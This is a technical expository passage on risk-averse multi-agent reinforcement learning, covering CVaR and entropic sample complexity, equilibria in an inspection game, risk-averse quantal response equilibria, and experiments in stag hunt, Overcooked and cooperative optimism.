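For static CVaR, learning to a given accuracy takes more samples as the tail probability lambda shrinks, even for a single decision between two actions. If each action loses B with a probability near lambda/2, a difference of delta between the two probabilities changes the CVaR by B × delta/lambda, and an agent needs about lambda/delta² trials to detect it. After K episodes the agent cannot reliably detect differences much smaller than √(lambda/K), so its regret can be of order B√(K/lambda). By the same calculation, an accuracy of epsilon takes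 about B²/(lambda × epsilon²) samples, which is consistent with the standard error of the CVaR estimate.

Entropic objectives are harder because a disaster can matter even if it is exponentially rare. Suppose one action costs a sure 0.35/beta in total. The other costs nothing unless a disaster occurs, which has probability p and costs 1 at each of H steps. The second action's risk is 0 if p is 0, and about 0.69/beta if p is exp(−beta H). The agent should therefore choose it in the first case and avoid it in the second, but needs about exp(beta H) trials to see a single disaster. With beta = 0.1, this is about 22,000 trials for 100 steps and 485 million for 200. If both actions can end in disaster, with slightly different probabilities near exp(−beta H), the detection argument used for CVaR shows that regret can grow like exp(beta H/2) × √K/beta once K is large.

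Ruszczyński and Zhang also cite a published lower bound for the entropic measure, showing that exponential dependence on the horizon is generally unavoidable. A simulator that can restart from any state does not help, because the rare event can occur in a single transition. The agent can only lower beta, shorten the horizon or get information about the disaster from outside its own samples.

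## Games between risk-averse agents

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution from which a player draws its action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies and care only about expected payoffs.

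*Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026) uses a small inspection game as a test case. Each cell lists the inspectee's payoff first and the inspector's second.

| | Inspector audits | Inspector does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee defects | 0, −3 | 5, −5 |
| Inspectee complies | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

No pair of fixed actions is stable. If the inspectee expects an audit, it complies. The inspector then skips the audit, the inspectee defects, and the inspector audits again. Risk-neutral players are in equilibrium when the inspectee defects with probability 0.6 and the inspector audits with probability 0.4, because each player is then indifferent between its two actions.

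### A game without an equilibrium

Suppose both players instead use CVaR at level 0.5 and apply it to their whole payoff, including the randomness from their own draws. Complying always has a risk of −3. If the inspector audits with probability a ≤ 0.5, defecting has a risk of 10a − 5. The two risks are equal at a = 0.2.

At the tie, this inspectee, unlike a risk-neutral player, is unwilling to toss a coin. With a fair coin it gets 0 with probability 0.1, 3 with probability 0.5 and 5 with probability 0.4. The worst half of these outcomes averages 2.4, so the coin has a risk of −2.4, which is worse than the −3 of either action. Every other mixture also has a risk above −3. The inspectee therefore always picks a single action, to which the inspector has a single best reply. The best replies cycle as before, so the game has no equilibrium.

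Vincent Crawford described this problem in 1990 for players whose preferences violate the independence axiom and who may refuse to randomise as an equilibrium requires. Amos Fiat and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2010 that, for a broad class of risk-averse players, almost every game has either an equilibrium in fixed actions or none at all, and that deciding whether one exists can be NP-complete. In the same year Michael Brautbar, Michael Kearns and Umar Syed avoided the problem by adding a third party, which draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player its part. Each player is then uncertain only about the others' actions, and every game has an equilibrium of this kind.

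### Leaving out the player's own draw

The usual convention has a similar effect without a third party. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, prove that an equilibrium exists if players are averse to their opponents' randomness but not to their own. The result holds for both the aggregate risk, where a player averages its payoff over its own random choice of action before applying the risk measure, and the action-by-action risk, where it computes the risk of each action and then averages.

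The proof depends on how a player's risk varies with its own strategy when the opponents' strategies are fixed. The action-by-action risk is linear in the player's own probabilities. The aggregate risk is convex, because mixing two strategies mixes their payoffs in each scenario and the convexity axiom then applies. In both cases, every mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. The inspection game lost its equilibrium because this property failed there. Since both kinds of risk are convex in the player's own strategy, J. B. Rosen's 1965 theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

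With CVaR at level lambda, the inspection game has an equilibrium in which the inspectee defects with probability 0.6 lambda and the inspector audits with probability 0.4 lambda. At level 0.5 these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. The aggregate and action-by-action versions give the same result because an audit leaves the inspectee worse off whichever action it draws, and defection leaves the inspector worse off whichever action the inspector draws.

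The proof also requires risk to vary continuously with the opponents' strategies. Mazumdar and colleagues assume a continuous penalty. CVaR's penalty jumps from 0 to infinity, but CVaR itself is continuous in the probabilities, so the argument still works. It does not work for the worst-case measure, if that means the largest loss with positive probability. An inspectee with this measure complies if there is any chance of an audit and defects if there is none. The inspector audits only if there is any chance of defection. No pair of strategies satisfies both rules, so the game again has no equilibrium, even though neither player is averse to its own randomness. The equilibrium disappears because the probabilities 0.6 lambda and 0.4 lambda approach "always comply, never audit" as lambda falls to 0, and an inspectee who is never audited would rather defect.

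### Is the convention necessary?

*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, the 2024 preprint of the same work, calls the convention necessary. The published version says only that it "appears to be necessary", which is still too strong for some risk measures.

A player who minimises the entropic risk of its payoff, including the randomness from its own mixed strategy, ranks gambles by the expectation of −exp(−beta X). Replacing each payoff x in the table with −exp(−beta x) gives an ordinary game, to which Nash's theorem applies. With beta = 0.5, the inspectee defects with probability 0.09 and the inspector audits with probability 0.15. The action-by-action risk gives the same equilibrium, because under either rule a player is willing to mix exactly those actions that tie for the lowest risk. The aggregate risk gives a different equilibrium, in which the inspectee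 defects with probability 0.06 and the inspector audits with probability 0.36.

The same reasoning applies to shortfall measures. If the same amount of cash makes each of two payoffs acceptable, it also makes a coin toss between them acceptable. Players with continuous shortfall measures are therefore willing to mix between equally good actions, and equilibria exist whether or not the players include their own randomization when they assess risk. For the expectile with k = 4, the inspectee defects with probability 3/11 and the inspector audits with probability 1/7.

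So the convention matters for measures such as CVaR, under which tossing a coin between two equally risky actions is riskier than taking either. Crawford reinterpreted the convention through what he called an equilibrium in beliefs, in which each player takes a definite action and the probabilities describe the opponents' uncertainty about which one it will be. A player then has no randomness of its own to be averse to, and the equilibrium conditions are the same as for the action-by-action risk. This reading fits a single encounter between strangers, but it fits less well when a player really runs a random number generator and must accept the result.

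### Players who make mistakes

An equilibrium may exist but be impossible to find in practice. Even for two risk-neutral players, no known algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium quickly in all games, and most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists. Risk aversion alone does not remove this difficulty, so Mazumdar and colleagues add a second departure from perfect rationality.

A quantal response is a noisy best response, in which the player gives better actions higher probability but never plays the best one with certainty. In the logit version, the odds of one action over another are exp(d/epsilon), where d is the difference in their values and epsilon is the noise level. If the inspector audits with probability 0.3, defecting is worth 3.5 to a risk-neutral inspectee and complying is worth 3. With epsilon = 0.5, the inspectee defects with probability 0.73. The player's behavior approaches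 a best response as epsilon falls to 0 and a uniformly random choice as epsilon grows.

A player can produce such responses by minimising its risk plus epsilon × nu(pi), where pi is its mixed strategy and nu is a strictly convex function. Setting nu to the negative entropy, the sum of pi log pi, gives the logit rule. Another choice is the log barrier, minus the sum of log pi, which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches 0. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) is a set of strategies in which every player minimises this objective given the others' strategies.

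### Why the payoffs drop out

Mazumdar and colleagues look for an RQE with no-regret learning, in which each player repeatedly adjusts its strategy so that in the long run it does about as well as it would have done with the best fixed strategy. In general this leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over all players' strategies such that no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed strategy of its own instead. It can involve coordination that independent players could not carry out, and it can include actions that are always worse than some alternative.

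To get more, they give each of two players an imaginary adversary, as in the dual representation of the aggregate risk. Adversary 1 replaces the strategy pi_2 of player 2 by a distribution p_1 that is worse for player 1, and incurs the penalty D_1(p_1, pi_2). Player 1 and adversary 1 minimise these losses:

- player 1: −E[payoff of player 1] − D_1(p_1, pi_2) + epsilon_1 nu_1(pi_1);
- adversary 1: E[payoff of player 1] + D_1(p_1, pi_2) − xi_1 nu_2(pi_2).

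Here E is the expectation when player 1 draws from pi_1 and its opponent draws from p_1. The term with xi_1 does not affect the adversary's choice, since the adversary does not control pi_2. It is there for the proof. Adding the two losses cancels the payoffs and the penalty and leaves

epsilon_1 nu_1(pi_1) − xi_1 nu_2(pi_2).

Player 2 and its adversary leave the same expression with the indices swapped. Give the first pair weight w and the second pair weight 1 − w. The total is then convex in both strategies if w × epsilon_1 ≥ (1 − w) × xi_2 and (1 − w) × epsilon_2 ≥ w × xi_1. Some w satisfies both inequalities exactly when

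epsilon_1 × epsilon_2 ≥ xi_1 × xi_2.

This is the condition in their theorem. To see why it helps, suppose that learning has reached a coarse correlated equilibrium of the four-player game. Each participant's loss is concave in the others' strategies, so its average loss at this equilibrium is at most its loss when everybody plays their average strategy. The weighted total of the losses is convex, so its value at the average strategies is at most its average value. Both can hold only if each participant's average loss equals its loss at the average strategies. No participant can then gain by deviating from the average strategies, and those of the two real players form an RQE.

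The size of xi depends on the risk measure. For entropic risk with the log barrier, adversary 1's loss contains, for each action of player 2, the term (xi_1 − p/beta_1) log pi, where p and pi are the probabilities of that action under p_1 and pi_2. This is concave if xi_1 is at least p/beta_1, and p is at most 1, so xi_1 = 1/beta_1 is enough. The condition becomes

(beta_1 × epsilon_1) × (beta_2 × epsilon_2) ≥ 1.

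If the same entropic player used logit noise, the required xi would grow without limit as the opponent's probabilities approach 0. Logit noise does work with a different penalty, the relative entropy with Q and the reference distribution swapped.

The condition does not depend on the payoffs, but the distance between the RQE and risk-neutral play does. If both players in the inspection game have a noise level of 0.2 with the log barrier, the condition requires beta to be at least 5. At beta = 5, the inspectee defects with probability 0.06 and the inspector audits with probability 0.91. The inspector's average payoff is 0.05, but it would get 2.49 if it never audited this inspectee. With the same noise and no risk aversion, the inspectee defects with probability 0.56 and the inspector audits with probability 0.38, which is close to the Nash equilibrium.

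A player who rarely makes mistakes must therefore be extremely risk-averse, unless its opponent is risk-averse or error-prone enough to compensate. The condition excludes pairs in which both players are nearly risk-neutral and nearly free of error, which are the pairs whose RQE is close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem identifies agents whose RQE is easy to compute in every game, which helps a designer who can choose the agents but not the game. It does not make Nash equilibria easier to compute.

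Zhang and Mazumdar weaken the condition for the same combination of entropic risk and log barrier to

16 × epsilon_1 × epsilon_2 × beta_1 × beta_2 > 1,

and prove that the RQE is then unique. Two equal players now need beta × epsilon above 1/4 instead of 1. In the inspection game with a noise level of 0.2, beta has to exceed 1.25. Just above that value the inspector still audits about 88% of the time.

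### Thirteen laboratory games

Mazumdar and colleagues also ask whether people behave like agents in the tractable region. They use twelve games from a 2008 study by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, and one from a 2003 paper by Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey. Each game has two players, each with two actions, and no equilibrium in fixed actions. In the 2003 game, the row player's safe action pays 200 or 160 and the risky action pays 370 or 10, depending on the column player's choice. For all thirteen games, some values of epsilon and beta inside the tractable region reproduce the players' average behaviour to within 1%.

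This is weak evidence, because each game provides only two numbers to match, the frequency of one action for each player, and the model has four adjustable parameters. Suppose that in the inspection game inspectees defected 30% of the time and inspectors audited 40% of the time. An inspectee with beta = 1 and a noise level of 0.92 fits this, and so does one with beta = 10 and a noise level of 1.57. The inspector fits with beta = 0.1 and a noise level of 0.97. In the original condition, the product is 0.09 with the first inspectee, which is outside the tractable region, and 1.5 with the second, which is inside. The observed frequencies therefore cannot show whether people are in the tractable region.

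An inspector with beta above 0.21 would audit more than half the time at any noise level, so the model cannot produce these frequencies with such a beta. A stronger test would estimate one set of parameters on some of the games and predict behaviour in the rest. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey found that risk aversion and noise together explain play better than either does alone, which supports combining them but does not support any particular range of parameters.

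### Games with many steps

In a Markov game, several agents share an environment, and their joint action determines the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Mazumdar and colleagues model each agent's risk aversion with two penalties, one on deviations from the opponents' strategies and one on deviations from the transition probabilities. They solve the game backwards from the last step. In each state, an agent's payoff for a joint action is its reward plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state. These payoffs define a one-step game, and its risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) gives the values for the previous step.

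With n players, each player's noise level must be at least the sum of the xi values that its opponents' risk measures require of it, so the requirement grows with the number of players. The theorem also assumes that the penalty is jointly convex in both of its arguments. This holds for entropic risk against one opponent but can fail against two. Suppose both opponents play action 1 for certain and the adversary leaves this unchanged. The penalty is 0, as it is if both play action 2. Averaging the two cases gives opponents who toss independent fair coins and an adversary who puts probability one half on "both play 1" and one half on "both play 2". The penalty is then the relative entropy log 2 ≈ 0.69, which exceeds the average of 0 and so violates joint convexity. Applying the theorem to entropic agents who face several independently randomising opponents therefore requires a further argument.

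If the agents do not know the transition probabilities, they can estimate them by drawing N next states from a simulator for every state and joint action, then run the same recursion on the estimates. The error shrinks as 1/√N. But the number of joint actions is the product of the agents' numbers of actions, so five agents with four actions each need 1,024N samples per state.

Mazumdar and colleagues illustrate the method with two agents on a grid with a cliff. An agent moves as intended with probability 0.9, but only with probability 0.5 when the other is close. The penalty for falling is 2, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1. When agent 2 is very risk-averse, it stays in a safe place and never goes to its goal. When it is less risk-averse, it walks to its goal, and agent 1 waits in a corner until the path is clear.

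### Convergence without a final step

Infinite-horizon games have no last step from which to start backward induction. In this setting, even coarse correlated equilibria are intractable to compute if strategies may depend only on the current state. Zhang and Mazumdar give the first learning algorithm that provably converges to an equilibrium in such strategies without restricting the payoffs. They consider two players who are averse to each other's randomness but neutral toward randomness in the environment.

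The proof relies on the Bellman update bringing any two value estimates closer together. For a single agent, monotonicity and cash invariance guarantee this. In a game, a change in the value estimates also changes the opponent's equilibrium strategy, which can push the estimates further apart. Under the condition on noise and risk aversion, the RQE moves by at most a fixed multiple of the change in payoffs. For entropic risk with the log barrier, this bound gives convergence only if the discount factor is below some threshold, so the guarantee may not cover agents that look far ahead.

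The algorithm is an actor-critic method whose step sizes make the actor learn faster than the critic, so that the actor's strategies stay close to the RQE for the critic's current estimates. In most actor-critic methods the critic learns faster, so that the actor is updated using accurate estimates. With a constant step size, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor proportional to the step size.

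In the inspection game, plain gradient descent by risk-neutral players fails to converge. With a noise level of 0.2, the strategies converge, and they do so faster the more risk-averse the players are. The largest experiment is a pursuit game in which two agents chase a third, whose policy is fixed, and both chasers score when either hits it. The table compares the final reward over five training runs with that of two standard multi-agent algorithms.

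| Algorithm | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse actor-critic | 36.74 | 2.65 |
| MAPPO | 35.50 | 4.91 |
| MADDPG | 30.20 | 9.53 |

The lead of 1.24 over MAPPO is smaller than the standard error of about 2.5 over five runs. The smaller spread between runs is the clearer benefit. Some experiments use parameters outside the region covered by the proof, so the theory does not explain all of this stability.

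### Large state spaces and unfamiliar partners

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, handle environments with too many states to list. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated values of rarely tried actions and solves for an approximate RQE in each state it meets. They measure regret by exploitability, the most that any player could gain by deviating alone, summed over K episodes of H steps. Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most of order

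L × B × √(d³ H³ K),

plus a term for approximation errors, where B bounds the values and L measures how much the environment's risk measure can amplify errors. The number of states does not appear. The error term is proportional to K, however, so the exploitability per episode falls to zero only if the agents also solve for the RQE and estimate the risks more and more accurately.

Gonzales and colleagues prefer the RQE to a Nash equilibrium because it is less sensitive to estimation error. Suppose two players both get 1 if they both choose A, alpha if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. A rule that selects the better equilibrium picks A when alpha is just below 1 and B when it is just above, so a tiny error in an estimated payoff can completely reverse the strategies. A unique RQE changes smoothly as the payoffs change. Gonzales and colleagues treat the RQE as always unique, but uniqueness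 depends on having enough noise and risk aversion. With alpha = 1, no risk aversion and logit noise of 0.1, the game has one equilibrium where both players choose A more than 99.99% of the time and another where they choose B as often. Both equilibria remain under mild risk aversion. Their explicit bounds also pair entropic risk with logit noise, the combination that the tractability conditions above do not cover.

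Their first experiment is a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid. If both agents hunt stag, each gets 4. An agent who hunts stag alone gets nothing, and an agent who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does. In the one-shot version, a risk-neutral agent hunts stag if it thinks its partner will do so with probability above 0.5. An entropic agent with beta = 1 needs a probability above 0.88. In training, the less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and reached team returns near 60, while the most risk-averse pairs settled on hare with returns near 20.

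Gonzales and colleagues then replaced some of the partner's moves with a fixed action. The hare hunters kept most of their return at every noise level, and the stag hunters lost much of theirs. Each result is a fraction of the team's own return without noise, which favours the cautious hare hunters. A stag team has to lose two thirds of its return of 60 before it falls to the hare hunters' 20.

The second experiment, in the cooking game Overcooked, gives a fairer comparison because all the risk-averse variants reached similar returns with their own partners. When the partner's moves were replaced 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return. Less risk-averse agents, risk-neutral quantal agents and agents trained towards Nash equilibria kept under 40%. When paired with a new partner that had learned a Nash equilibrium, moderately risk-averse agents earned two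 to three times as much as the partner. Risk-neutral quantal agents did about as well as Nash-trained agents in such pairings, so the advantage seems to come from risk aversion rather than noise.

### Optimism about a partner

In a purely cooperative task, caution can keep agents away from the best joint plan. Each agent's part of the plan fails while the others have not yet learned theirs, so they all abandon the plan. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation and have long countered it by making agents react less to bad surprises than to good ones, which is the opposite of what the risk-averse Q-learning described earlier does.

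Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace such rules of thumb with a convex risk measure used in reverse. All agents receive the same reward. Let Q(s, a) be the value of joint action a in state s. Instead of minimising the risk of Q, the agents maximise the risk of −Q, which for the entropic measure is

V(s) = (1/beta) log E[exp(beta Q(s, a))].

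In the dual representation, a helper replaces the adversary. It shifts probability towards better joint actions and incurs a penalty proportional to the relative entropy, so V is the value of a somewhat improved version of the current policy. The agents are optimistic about their partners' actions but remain risk-neutral about the environment's transitions.

The helper also improves the agent's own draw, so this evaluation departs from the usual convention. With the entropic measure, the agent still picks the action with the highest average of exp(beta Q) over its partners' moves. In the stag hunt, an agent with beta = 1 that ranks its actions this way hunts stag when its partner's probability of doing so exceeds 0.12.

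Zhang and colleagues derive a policy gradient for this objective that weights each action by the exponential of beta times its advantage, Q minus V. As beta tends to 0, this gradient becomes the ordinary risk-neutral one. Their decentralised learning rule also relies on deterministic transitions. On cooperative benchmarks, the resulting algorithms coordinated more reliably than risk-neutral learners and earlier optimistic methods.

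Optimism helps here because the partners are learning too. If one agent keeps hunting stag, the other learns that hunting stag together earns 4 and joins in. But if the partner does not learn and hunts stag only 20% of the time, the optimistic agent still hunts stag and earns 0.8 on average, although hunting hare would have earned 2.
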